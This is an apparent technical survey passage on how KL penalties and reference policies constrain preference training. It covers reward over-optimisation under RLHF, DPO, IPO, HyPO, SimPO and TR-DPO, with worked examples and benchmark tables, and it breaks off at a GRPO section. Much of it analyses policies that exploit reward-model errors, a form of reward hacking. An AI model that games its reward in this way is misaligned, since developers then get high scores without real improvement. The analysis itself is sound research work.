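With the heavy tail, the KL approaches zero as t grows, while the gain in reward remains. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean, any target reward and any KL above zero, however small, some policy reaches the target within that KL. If the true value V is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference policy can't have changed the average of V by much. So no choice of β rules out policies that earn an enormous proxy reward but are hardly more useful than the model they started from.

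These results do not require the error X to be independent of the true value V, but the result that rules out over-optimisation does. If V and X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average true value grows without limit as β approaches zero.

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues show what can happen without it. In their example, true values follow a standard normal distribution, and the reward model is exactly right about responses with values below −1 or above 1. For responses in between, its errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 2. The reward model is right on average at every level of quality, and its errors are light-tailed. Yet the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large errors, so selecting for ever higher scores brings the average true value back to zero.

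To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 responses from a chat model looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences that this model scored unusually highly. The best sequence they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, and doing so would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. These results suggest light tails, but no search can cover every possible sequence, and the distribution of scores is only indirect evidence about the distribution of errors.

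If reward models have light-tailed errors, something else must explain why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall. Kwa and colleagues think the likely cause is dependence between error and value, since a policy that exploits errors may activate features of the reward model associated with bad responses. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones. In either case, they prove that harmful low-KL policies can exist, not that training will find them. They expect that reward and KL would more often grow together. A bounded reward, such as a check that returns 0 or 1, removes the heavy-tailed problem.

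### Later experiments

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compares KL-penalised training with an objective that rewards entropy and has no reference policy. The experiments use Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The penalised runs stayed stable, and their KL grew only slowly after an initial rise. Without the reference policy, the KL kept growing, and the 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised severely at a KL that the other two sizes had reached without doing so. Tightening PPO's clip range to as little as 0.0001 did not prevent this.

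This result supports the penalty more than Gao and colleagues' result does, and it shows that clipping can't always replace the penalty. But the two findings are compatible, because a penalty that works like early stopping would also keep a run stable. The alternative here was an entropy reward, which itself pushes the policy away from the reference, so the drift may be worse than with no extra term.

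Aouad and colleagues returned to the gold-model design with much newer and larger models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the preferences, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The study asks how far a policy should move given the number of comparisons, M, behind its reward model. In their theoretical model, the gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)}),

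where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a KL of about log(pM), the policy has used up what the comparisons can reveal, and further optimisation risks exploiting errors.

Because of the logarithm, extra data helps, but slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles the useful KL, from about 7 to 13 nats, and raises the limit on the gain by less than 40%. In the experiments, the highest gold score closely followed √(log M), with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. Log M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, so the results support slow growth more firmly than the exact formula.

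Aouad and colleagues obtained these results both with best-of-n and by reweighting 8,192 sampled responses per prompt according to the closed-form optimum of the penalised objective. They did not train any policies with reinforcement learning, so they did not repeat Gao and colleagues' comparison of penalties. A limit of 13 nats also can't be used directly as a target for PPO, because PPO needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement.

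Collecting new comparisons, as Anthropic did, moves the limit instead of holding the policy below it. Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve to estimate the benefit. If k rounds of training each cover an equal share of the distance d, and each round starts with a new reward model that follows the same curve, the final gold score is bd log k higher than with a single round. Going from one round to two adds 0.69 bd, and going from two to three adds only 0.41 bd. In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, described in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on new feedback slowed over-optimisation, but the gains also shrank with each round.

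## How does DPO stay near a reference model without computing a KL term?

DPO trains the policy directly on human comparisons, much like training a classifier, without the separate reward model or policy samples used for InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant. The reference policy appears only inside the loss. Rafailov and colleagues derived this loss from the same penalised objective that RLHF uses, so in theory both methods lead to the same policy. In practice, a dataset contains only a tiny share of possible responses, and the loss does little to control the rest.

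### From the optimal policy to a loss

Each training example consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that every response has a reward and that only the difference between two rewards determines how often people prefer one response to the other:

p(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

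The scores of InstructGPT's and Anthropic's reward models are on this same log-odds scale.

RLHF fits the reward to the comparisons and then searches for the policy that is optimal for that reward. DPO starts from the policy instead, using the expression for a reward in terms of its optimal policy:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The intractable term Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between their rewards. Write Δ_w and Δ_l for the log-ratios of the preferred and the rejected response. The probability of the observed preference is then σ(β(Δ_w − Δ_l)), and the loss for one pair is its negative logarithm:

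L = −log σ(β(Δ_w − Δ_l)).

The product βΔ is the policy's implicit reward for a response, and β(Δ_w − Δ_l) is the margin. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference policy gives every response some probability, any reward function can be written in this form after adding a constant for each prompt, which doesn't change the optimal policy.

The reference policy affects DPO's gradient through the margin. Each update raises the log-probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, with a weight of β σ(−margin). The σ factor is 0.5 when training starts, because the policy equals the reference and the margin is zero. It falls to 0.12 at a margin of 2 and to 0.007 at a margin of 5, so pairs that the policy already separates well have little further effect. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a baseline that raises and lowers these probabilities without the weight. Its summaries of Reddit posts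 consisted mostly of the word "when".

### What is left to choose

DPO doesn't estimate the KL during training. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) points out that the reference policy contributes a fixed offset to each preference pair. A developer can therefore compute the offset once before training.

As in RLHF, the reference is normally the SFT model. If the SFT model that produced the responses is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use it as the reference, to reduce the mismatch with the model that produced the data. They did this for Anthropic's dialogue comparisons, starting from a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model.

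*Direct Preference Optimization* sets β to 0.1 by default and to 0.5 for Reddit summaries, and reports almost no tuning. In DPO, each response has a log-ratio, which is the log of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. β multiplies the difference between two responses' log-ratios to give the log-odds that one is preferred, instead of multiplying a separate penalty. If people prefer one response 73% of the time, the log-odds are about 1, so the two log-ratios should differ by about 10 nats at β = 0.1 and 2 nats at β = 0.5. A smaller β therefore requires a larger change in the policy to express the same preference.

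Rafailov and colleagues tested how well DPO trades reward against distance from the reference model by training GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. The training data had six preference pairs for each of 25,000 prompts. They made 22 training runs with different methods and settings, and measured the reward and the reverse KL every 100 steps. DPO got more reward than PPO at every KL, even when PPO had access to the true reward. So a policy can stay close to the reference without an explicit penalty. The test suited DPO well, though, because the reference policy had written the responses in the training pairs.

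### The loss does not fix the distance

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in the use of the reference model. This holds at the theoretical optimum, but the loss on a single preference pair constrains the policy much less because it depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-ratios (the log of the policy's probability over the reference's). With β = 0.1 and log-ratios of +1 for the preferred response and −1 for the rejected one, the margin is 0.2 and the loss is 0.598, down from 0.693 at the start of training. If both log-ratios fall by 5, to −4 and −6, the margin and the loss stay the same.

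The probability that leaves the two responses has to go somewhere. Suppose the reference policy gives each of them a probability of 0.3 and spreads the remaining 0.4 over other responses:

| Policy | Preferred | Rejected | All others | Reverse KL (nats) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Log-ratios +1 and −1 | 0.815 | 0.110 | 0.074 | 0.58 | 0.598 |
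| Log-ratios −4 and −6, others in the same proportions as before | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.994 | 0.88 | 0.598 |
| Log-ratios −4 and −6, the rest on one response with reference probability 10^−6 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.994 | 13.7 | 0.598 |

The last three policies fit the comparison equally well, although the last one almost always produces a response that the reference policy would produce once in a million attempts. If the data also included comparisons involving the other responses, the loss would differ between these policies.

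During DPO training, the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected response often fall, and this is not always a fault. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses whose features lie on a line, so the model treats the second as halfway between the first and the third. Each starts with a probability of one third, and the data contain only a preference for the second over the third. Moving the policy along the line in the preferred direction can change the probabilities to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Both responses in the pair, including the preferred one, become less likely, but the policy has improved if the first response is the best of the three, as the direction of the preference suggests.

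Developers can also add a loss term to keep the preferred response from becoming too unlikely. *RbtAct* (2026), which trains a model to write peer-review comments that authors will act on, keeps the SFT model as a fixed reference and adds −λ log π(y_w|x) to the DPO loss, with a small λ. Lowering both log-ratios by 5 then raises the loss by 5λ. This term helps keep the preferred responses in the dataset probable, but it doesn't measure the KL on responses the policy generates.

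### When every label agrees

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, found that KL regularisation can fail even for the two responses in a pair. If people always prefer y_w to y_l, the Bradley-Terry model can match this only with an infinite difference in reward. The optimal policy then gives y_l a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. The KL term restrains the policy less as preferences become more one-sided.

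Small samples make preferences look more one-sided than they are. If 80% of people would prefer y_w, there is about a 50% chance that three labellers will all choose it. With one label per pair, every observed preference is unanimous, and DPO can always reduce the loss by widening the margin.

RLHF has the same problem in theory, since its reward model is trained with the same loss. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is more robust in practice because the reward model underfits. Its scores stay finite, so the KL penalty still has some effect when the policy is trained on them. DPO loses this protection by removing the reward model, although early stopping can partly replace it.

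Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), replaces the Bradley-Terry reward with the probability that a response beats another response drawn from the data. A probability can't exceed 1, so unanimous labels no longer imply an infinite reward. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) writes the loss for one pair as

L_IPO = (β(Δ_w − Δ_l) − ½)².

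IPO's loss is smallest when the two log-ratios differ by 1/(2β), or 5 nats at β = 0.1. If the reference policy gives each of two responses a probability of 50% and people always prefer the first, IPO's optimum gives the second a probability of about 0.7%, while DPO's gives it zero. At β = 1, IPO's optimum gives the second response 38%, so β still controls how far the policy moves from the reference.

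The case against DPO is strongest when the policy can fit each pair separately. A language model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so it may not be able to push every margin towards infinity, and a short run stops well before that point. Overfitting also doesn't always make the responses worse. The developers of Zephyr, a chat model trained with DPO, found that their models overfit the comparisons without performing worse, and used the final checkpoint. IPO doesn't solve the problem in the table either, because its loss also depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Lowering both by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged.

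### Responses outside the data

Song and colleagues formalise this remaining problem as a difference between DPO and RLHF. For DPO, they require global coverage, which means that for some constant C, no policy the training could produce gives any response more than C times its reference probability. Under this condition, the gap between DPO's policy and the optimum is at most proportional to C times the square root of the mean squared error in DPO's implicit reward.

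Without coverage there is no such guarantee. In the paper's counterexample, the reference policy produces only two of three possible responses. The implicit reward is slightly too low for both, so some of the probability moves to the third. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.01 moves 9.5% of the probability. Because the third response has a reference probability of zero, the reverse KL is infinite, even though the implicit reward is nearly right on every response the reference policy can produce.

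RLHF avoids this as long as its reward model's scores are bounded. The optimal policy must do at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference policy, whose penalty is zero. Its KL penalty therefore can't exceed its gain in average reward over the reference. If all scores lie between −R and R, that gain is at most 2R, so the KL is at most 2R/β. The penalty can enforce this limit because it is computed on the policy's own samples, including responses that no labeller has seen.

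It is unclear how large this theoretical difference is in practice. A real language model gives every string some probability, so the KL is never infinite. RLHF's bound is also loose. With scores between −5 and 5 and β = 0.1, it allows a KL of 100 nats, which is more than DPO's KL in either of Song and colleagues' own summarisation experiments. They also point out that a policy with a bounded KL can still make some responses exponentially more likely than the reference does.

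Their experiments give better evidence that the missing penalty matters. Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO) keeps the DPO loss on the labelled pairs, but also samples responses from the current policy and adds a reverse KL penalty on them. These samples need no labels. On Reddit summaries of at most 53 tokens, with GPT-4 as the judge and three random seeds, HyPO improved both measures for both sizes of Pythia model:

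| Model | Method | Win rate against human summaries | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO also limited the drift better than DPO when training ran for five passes over the data instead of one. The gain was smaller on general chat, where an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had a length-controlled win rate of 30.7% on AlpacaEval 2 with HyPO, compared with 28.4% with DPO. This benchmark compares a model's responses with GPT-4's and corrects for the judge's preference for longer responses.

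The HyPO penalty came with both a lower KL and better responses, whereas the penalty in Gao and colleagues' PPO experiments did not improve the policy at a given KL. The two results don't conflict, because PPO already trains on fresh samples that the reward model scores, while DPO trains without information about the policy's own responses, which HyPO adds. HyPO is more complex than DPO because it generates text during training, but it still needs no reward model or value function. Its win rates on summaries remained below those reported for PPO.

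### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

The original DPO paper left open whether a slight late decline in one of its dialogue runs was over-optimisation. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested this on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters using DPO, IPO and SLiC, a similar method whose hinge loss falls to zero once a pair's margin is large enough. They tried seven values of β for each combination of model size and method, and evaluated four intermediate checkpoints and the final model from a single pass over the data. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with those in the dataset on 256 held-out prompts.

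All three methods over-optimised, with win rates rising and then falling as the KL from the reference policy grew. The runs with the smallest β, which moved furthest from the reference, mostly peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse while their KL kept growing. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KLs than the larger ones and began to over-optimise almost immediately. IPO generally ended at a lower KL than DPO for the same β and over-optimised less, and at 6.9 billion parameters it hardly over-optimised at all. This fits Azar and colleagues' argument that a fixed target margin keeps the KL term effective.

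Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL. But a quadratic in √KL fits about as well, so the data are stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than that they follow Gao and colleagues' formula. With only 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, large enough to make the exact position of a peak uncertain.

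Over-optimisation is harder to explain in DPO because there is no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues attribute it to the freedom shown in the four-policy table. A dataset contains far fewer comparisons than there are possible responses, so many policies can reach the same loss, and some of them put most of their probability on responses that are not in the data. They reproduced this with a small recurrent network that chose among three actions at each step. After training on a single preference, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, though the amounts varied between runs.

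A developer cannot tell from the training statistics when this happens. For DPO, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly had a clear relation to the win rate. Deciding when to stop therefore requires a separate evaluation, as with RLHF. Tightening the constraint does not fully solve the problem, because response length explained more of the implicit reward in the most constrained runs and in the smallest models. The study suggests that a policy with little room to change may learn the simplest pattern in the preferences first.

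### How small β can be

In these experiments β did control the distance, since the final KL clearly depended on β for each method. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, looked for the best β on general instructions. They trained two 7-billion-parameter SFT models, one based on Mistral and the other (Tulu 2) on Llama 2, with 64,000 comparisons scored by GPT-4. The last two columns show how often the implicit reward and the policy's probabilities were higher for the better response in held-out pairs.

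| β | Mistral: AlpacaEval 2 score | Tulu 2: AlpacaEval 2 score | Mistral: implicit reward correct | Mistral: policy correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.6 | 8.5 | 50% | 44% |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 9.4 | 72% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 74% | 51% |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 10.5 | 75% | 54% |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 7.9 | 75% | 61% |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | degenerate | 77% | 70% |

The best β was 0.01 for Mistral and 0.02 for Tulu 2, five to ten times smaller than the 0.1 that both models' original developers had used. Halving β from there lowered Mistral's score by about four points and lowered Tulu 2's below its score without DPO. The benchmark has only 804 prompts, so differences of about a point may be noise, but these drops are too large to be.

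The last column shows why a smaller β can help. DPO's loss depends on how much more the policy favours y_w over y_l than the reference policy does, not on whether the policy makes y_w more probable than y_l. Suppose the reference policy makes the rejected response e^50 times as probable as the preferred one, which can happen when one is much longer. To reverse that order, the log-ratio for y_w must exceed the log-ratio for y_l by more than 50 nats. At a difference of 50 nats, β = 0.1 gives a margin of 5 and a σ factor of 0.007 in the gradient, so the pair has almost no further effect on training. With β = 0.01, the margin is only 0.5 and the factor is still 0.38.

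Liu and colleagues found that weakening the constraint with a smaller β left more tokens with extreme changes in probability, which they think is the likely cause of the degeneration. They also tried replacing the ratio to the reference policy with two other reward definitions, one of which used only the policy's probability, but neither beat DPO at its best β. So the reference policy was useful in this setting, as long as its constraint was weak enough.

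### Changing the reference policy

The reference doesn't have to be the model that training starts from. Liu and colleagues tried two more capable models as references and found that a stronger reference helped only when it was similar to the model in training, probably because of a shared architecture or shared pretraining data. In *sDPO*'s (2024) experiments with two 7-billion-parameter models, the best reference was another 7-billion-parameter model already trained with DPO, which did better than a far more capable 70-billion-parameter model. *sDPO* attributes this to the earlier preference training, but similarity could also explain it. Its proposed method needs no outside model because it trains on the data in stages and uses more aligned models from its own training as references.

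Gorbatovski and colleagues go further in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) and update the reference policy while DPO is running. Their method, TR-DPO, has two versions. A hard update copies the policy's parameters into the reference after a set number of steps. A soft update mixes the two sets of parameters:

new reference = α × policy + (1 − α) × old reference.

As a pair's margin grows in DPO, its influence on the gradient shrinks. A hard update, which replaces the reference with the current policy, resets every log-ratio to zero. A pair with a margin of 5 then goes from a σ factor of 0.007 to 0.5 and starts to push the policy again. This explains the case for updating the reference more accurately than *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which says that with a fixed reference the KL penalty grows until it dominates the loss. DPO has no separate penalty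 that could do so.

The updates also loosen the constraint on the total distance. Suppose each round of training reaches its optimum for the same reward r, and the result becomes the next reference. Each round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(r/β), so after k rounds the policy is proportional to

π_ref(y) exp(k r(y)/β),

where π_ref is the original reference. This is the optimum for a single round with a coefficient of β/k. Five rounds at β = 0.1 therefore end at the same policy as one round at 0.02, which is in the range that Liu and colleagues found best.

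Liu and colleagues cite TR-DPO, by Gorbatovski and colleagues, as evidence that updating the reference improves DPO. The calculation suggests that some of the improvement may come from a weaker constraint, which a developer could also get by lowering β. Updating the reference and lowering β are not equivalent in practice, because real runs stop before the optimum and soft updates change the reference gradually. A fair test would compare TR-DPO with ordinary DPO at its best β and measure how far each policy moves from the original SFT model.

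## What takes the place of the reference model in SimPO?

In DPO, the reference policy contributes one number to each preference pair, the difference between its log-probabilities for the two responses. SimPO replaces this number with the same constant for every pair, and divides each of the policy's log-probabilities by the length of the response. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) reported clear gains over DPO on chat benchmarks. Later comparisons that tuned the two methods more evenly found them about equal on chat, with SimPO slightly behind on mathematics.

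### The loss

The SimPO loss for one preference pair is

L = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ ),

where |y| is the number of tokens in y. The reward of a response is β times its average log-probability per token. The target margin γ is the amount by which the preferred response's reward should exceed the rejected one's.

With β = 2 and γ = 1, average log-probabilities of −0.8 for the preferred response and −1.0 for the rejected one give rewards of −1.6 and −2.0. The rewards differ by 0.4, which is 0.6 short of the margin, so the loss is −log σ(−0.6), or about 1.04. The policy already favours the preferred response, but the gradient still pushes the two apart with a weight of σ(0.6), or about 0.65. The weight drops to 0.5 when the averages differ by γ/β, here 0.5 nats per token, and keeps shrinking as the gap grows. Unlike IPO, SimPO does not penalise a policy for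 overshooting its target.

SimPO's β scales a reward and is not a KL coefficient, since nothing in the loss measures a divergence. Meng and colleagues recommend values of 2.0 to 2.5, which are much larger than DPO's 0.01 or 0.1, but most of the difference arises because SimPO averages log-probability over the tokens in a response. For two responses of 200 tokens each, β = 2 multiplies the difference in total log-probability by 0.01, the value that worked best for DPO on Mistral in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Length-normalised DPO, which keeps the reference policy but divides each log-ratio by the response's length, needs similarly large values. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training chat models, uses β = 5.

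### Why Meng and colleagues dropped the reference

SimPO drops the reference model partly to save time and memory. Without the reference model's forward passes, training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on eight H100s took about 20% less time than with a standard DPO implementation and used about 10% less peak memory per GPU. The paper notes that DPO can use as little memory if it runs those forward passes before training.

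The other reason was that DPO's reward depends on the reference policy, which is not used when the trained model generates text. Meng and colleagues found that, after DPO training, the policy gave the preferred response a lower average log-probability than the rejected one in almost half of the training pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly. SimPO removes this discrepancy by using the average log-probability as the reward.

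I find this argument only partly convincing. Beam search often ranks candidates by average log-probability, but a model that samples token by token produces a response according to its total probability, not its average. Better ranking also doesn't guarantee better text. When Meng and colleagues raised γ, the share of held-out pairs ranked correctly kept rising, while the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell.

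### A uniform reference and a fixed margin

SimPO can also be read as DPO with an uninformative reference. Suppose the reference policy gives each of the V tokens in the vocabulary the same probability, 1/V. The average log-ratio of a response is then

(1/|y|) log π(y|x) + log V.

The log V term is the same for both responses, so it cancels in their difference. SimPO is therefore length-normalised DPO with a uniform reference, plus the margin γ.

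*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* reaches a related result by repeating DPO's derivation with an objective that rewards entropy instead of penalising KL. The normalising constant cancels again, which leaves a loss on the policy's own log-probabilities. The paper stresses that SimPO's length normalisation and margin are practical additions that do not follow from this derivation. The derivation therefore does not fully explain SimPO's performance, since SimPO without length normalisation did worse than DPO on AlpacaEval 2.

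SimPO subtracts a fixed margin where DPO subtracts the reference's offset. In the example above, suppose the reference had averages of −1.0 for the preferred response and −0.8 for the rejected one, so the policy has reversed their order. Length-normalised DPO at the same β then has a reward difference of 0.8 and a loss of 0.37. If the policy had instead started with its current averages, its DPO loss would be 0.69. SimPO's loss is 1.04 in both cases, because it depends only on the policy's current averages. SimPO also sets the same target gap for every pair, including pairs where the starting model strongly favoured the rejected response and has furthest to go.

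*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* argues that a constant is still a reasonable substitute for the reference's offset. In a DPO run on a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the offset stayed within a fairly narrow range. But the plotted values are batch averages, which can be steady even when the offsets of individual pairs vary widely.

### What keeps the policy from drifting

Meng and colleagues attribute SimPO's stability to a small learning rate, preference data that covers many domains and tasks, and the ability of large language models to learn from new data without forgetting what they knew. They used learning rates from 3 × 10^−7 to 10^−6, compared with 2 × 10^−5 for supervised fine-tuning. They made one pass over the data in batches of 128, which is fewer than 500 updates on UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 preference pairs.

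The SimPO paper also measured the KL divergence from the reference model during training and found it "reasonably small". A larger β reduced it for both SimPO and DPO, though more sharply for DPO. In SimPO, this is because a larger β with the same γ means that a smaller difference in average log-probability is enough to reach the margin.

The measurement used preferred responses from a held-out set, not responses sampled from the trained policy. It therefore can't rule out the failure described for DPO, in which probability moves to responses that appear in no preference pair. The experiment also varied β rather than the three factors, so it doesn't show how much each factor contributes. Meng and colleagues saw no collapse in well-tuned runs, but they warn that without a reference, a model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate.

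### The results of 2024

Meng and colleagues used two kinds of starting model in the main comparison. In the "Base" settings, they fine-tuned a pretrained model themselves and then trained it on UltraFeedback. In the "Instruct" settings, they took a released chat model, sampled five responses to each prompt, and paired the ones a reward model scored highest and lowest. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates. Arena-Hard has 500 technical prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo judges each response against one from an older GPT-4.

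| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2: DPO | AlpacaEval 2: SimPO | Arena-Hard: DPO | Arena-Hard: SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Base | 15.1 | 21.5 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
| Mistral 7B, Instruct | 26.8 | 32.1 | 16.3 | 21.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, Base | 18.2 | 22.0 | 15.9 | 23.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, Instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 | 32.6 | 33.8 |

Length normalisation mattered most. Without it, the Mistral Base model's score on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5 to 11.9, and the model wrote long, repetitive text. Setting the margin γ to zero lowered the score to 16.8, still above DPO's. On Mistral Instruct, removing the margin lowered the score only from 32.1 to 30.9, while removing length normalisation lowered it by 13 points.

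Knowledge mostly survived. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, SimPO's largest loss was 1.4 points. Grade-school mathematics fared much worse, as these GSM8K scores show:

| Starting model | Before | After DPO | After SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Base | 28.1 | 21.8 | 22.2 |
| Mistral 7B, Instruct | 40.5 | 40.3 | 35.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, Base | 46.3 | 38.7 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, Instruct | 68.7 | 49.8 | 50.7 |

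DPO lost nearly 19 points in mathematics on the strongest model despite its reference policy, so the reference did not reliably prevent such losses either. In two settings, though, SimPO lost 5 to 7 points more than DPO. Meng and colleagues suggest the training data, the hyperparameters or mismatched chat templates as possible causes of the losses.

### Comparisons with more even tuning

Meng and colleagues tuned every method and stressed how much tuning matters, but they searched more settings for SimPO than for DPO. They list three values of β for DPO (0.01, 0.05 and 0.1), and two values of β and six of γ for SimPO, which makes up to twelve combinations.

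*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2025) compares eight methods, testing at least six values of β for each and, in most cases, several learning rates. On chat data, DPO's best β was 0.003 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.005 for Mistral 7B. Both are below the smallest value in the SimPO paper's search, so its DPO baselines may have been held too close to the reference model.

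The comparison also included the loss from *ORPO* (2024), which has no reference policy either. It combines the ordinary supervised loss with a term that raises the odds of the preferred response relative to those of the rejected one. Gorbatovski and colleagues did the supervised fine-tuning first and then trained on the odds term alone, which worked better than the original combination.

On Arena-Hard, the tuned Llama 3.1 8B models scored 19.0 with DPO, 21.5 with SimPO and 20.9 with ORPO, with overlapping confidence intervals of about two points either way. Removing the reference model therefore caused no measurable loss in chat performance, but SimPO no longer had its large advantage.

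On mathematics there was a small gap. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on about 53,000 pairs of worked solutions and averaged their accuracy over six benchmarks:

| Model | Before | DPO | SimPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.2% | 30.2% | 28.9% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.0% | 32.8% | 31.5% | 32.8% |

SimPO scores 1.3 points below DPO at both model sizes, a larger gap than variation between random seeds would explain. The lack of a reference model is unlikely to be the whole cause, because ORPO also has none and matches DPO at 14 billion parameters. At that size, about 70% of the gap between SimPO and DPO comes from a single benchmark, MinervaMath. All three methods improved considerably at mathematics when the preference data was about mathematics, which suggests that the GSM8K losses came more from the data than from the lack of a KL term.

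A reference model may be more useful when the starting model is poorly trained. When Gorbatovski and colleagues used only 1% to 5% of their supervised data before preference training, DPO and IPO did better than the methods without a reference. With 10% or more, every method came close to its full performance. This runs against Meng and colleagues' suggestion that staying close to a weak reference may not help.

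Two other comparisons used similar starting models. *Tulu 3* found that SimPO lowered the average score of an early checkpoint from 55.7 to 51.8 with one setting and 52.9 with another. Length-normalised DPO produced scores from 46.8 to 57.3 across six settings, so two runs are too few to judge SimPO. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tried four combinations of β and γ on the released 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model, with different preference data. SimPO raised the average score by 5.2 points, about one point less than DPO did.

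### Setting β and γ

SimPO's best settings vary a great deal between tasks. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments, the best β was 0.5 for summaries, 1 or 2 for chat, and 20, the largest value they tried, for mathematics. The best ratio γ/β on mathematics was 0.8 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.05 for the larger one. DPO's best β also varied more than thirtyfold, from 0.003 to 0.1, but DPO has no second parameter to tune.

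The two parameters interact because changing β alone changes the target gap per token. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) reports that SimPO collapsed when trained for three passes over the data with β = 0.1, a normal value for DPO. At that β, even a margin of 0.3 sets a target gap of 3 nats per token, so the preferred response's tokens would have to be about 20 times as probable as the rejected one's on (geometric) average. *ξ-DPO* (2026) replaces both parameters with one, which a developer sets before training from the distribution of reward gaps.

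*A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) found that the best runs of SimPO and DPO scored almost the same, but SimPO did better on average across the settings tried. Length-normalised DPO, which keeps the reference model, had the same advantage, so the robustness seems to come from averaging over tokens rather than from dropping the reference. Length-normalised DPO also stayed closer to the SFT model than SimPO did.

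### Bringing a reference back

Length-normalised DPO is the simplest way to combine SimPO's averaging with a reference model. *Tulu 3* adopted it, and *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used it to compare preference datasets, with β = 5 for seven of its eight models. *Pre-DPO* (2025) first trains a model with DPO or SimPO, then uses that model as a guiding reference for further preference training. It reports gains over both methods but requires an extra round of training.

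How much a reference matters also depends on where the responses come from. In the reinforcement-learning runs described earlier, *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* applied the entropy objective behind SimPO to freshly sampled responses. At a learning rate of 10^−6, all three sizes of Pythia model over-optimised, though KL-penalised training worked well at that rate. At 10^−7, the 1-billion-parameter model improved on its SFT baseline, but it did about as well without the entropy term.

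The experiments used one random seed per setting and left out SimPO's margin, which needs pairs of responses. Still, they suggest that the small learning rate, the first item on Meng and colleagues' list, does more than anything in the objective to take the place of the reference model.

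## Why did GRPO move the penalty from the reward to the loss?

GRPO returns to reinforcement learning with freshly sampled responses and an explicit KL penalty, but it puts the penalty in the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. Shao and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *DeepSeekMath* to train a 7-billion-parameter language model to solve mathematics problems. They explain the move briefly, saying that a separate KL term avoids "complicating the calculation" of the advantage. GRPO computes advantages by rescaling rewards, so it would also rescale any penalty included in the reward. That is a good reason to keep the penalty out of the rescaling, but it doesn't show that the penalty has to be a differentiated term in the loss.

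### Advantages without a value function

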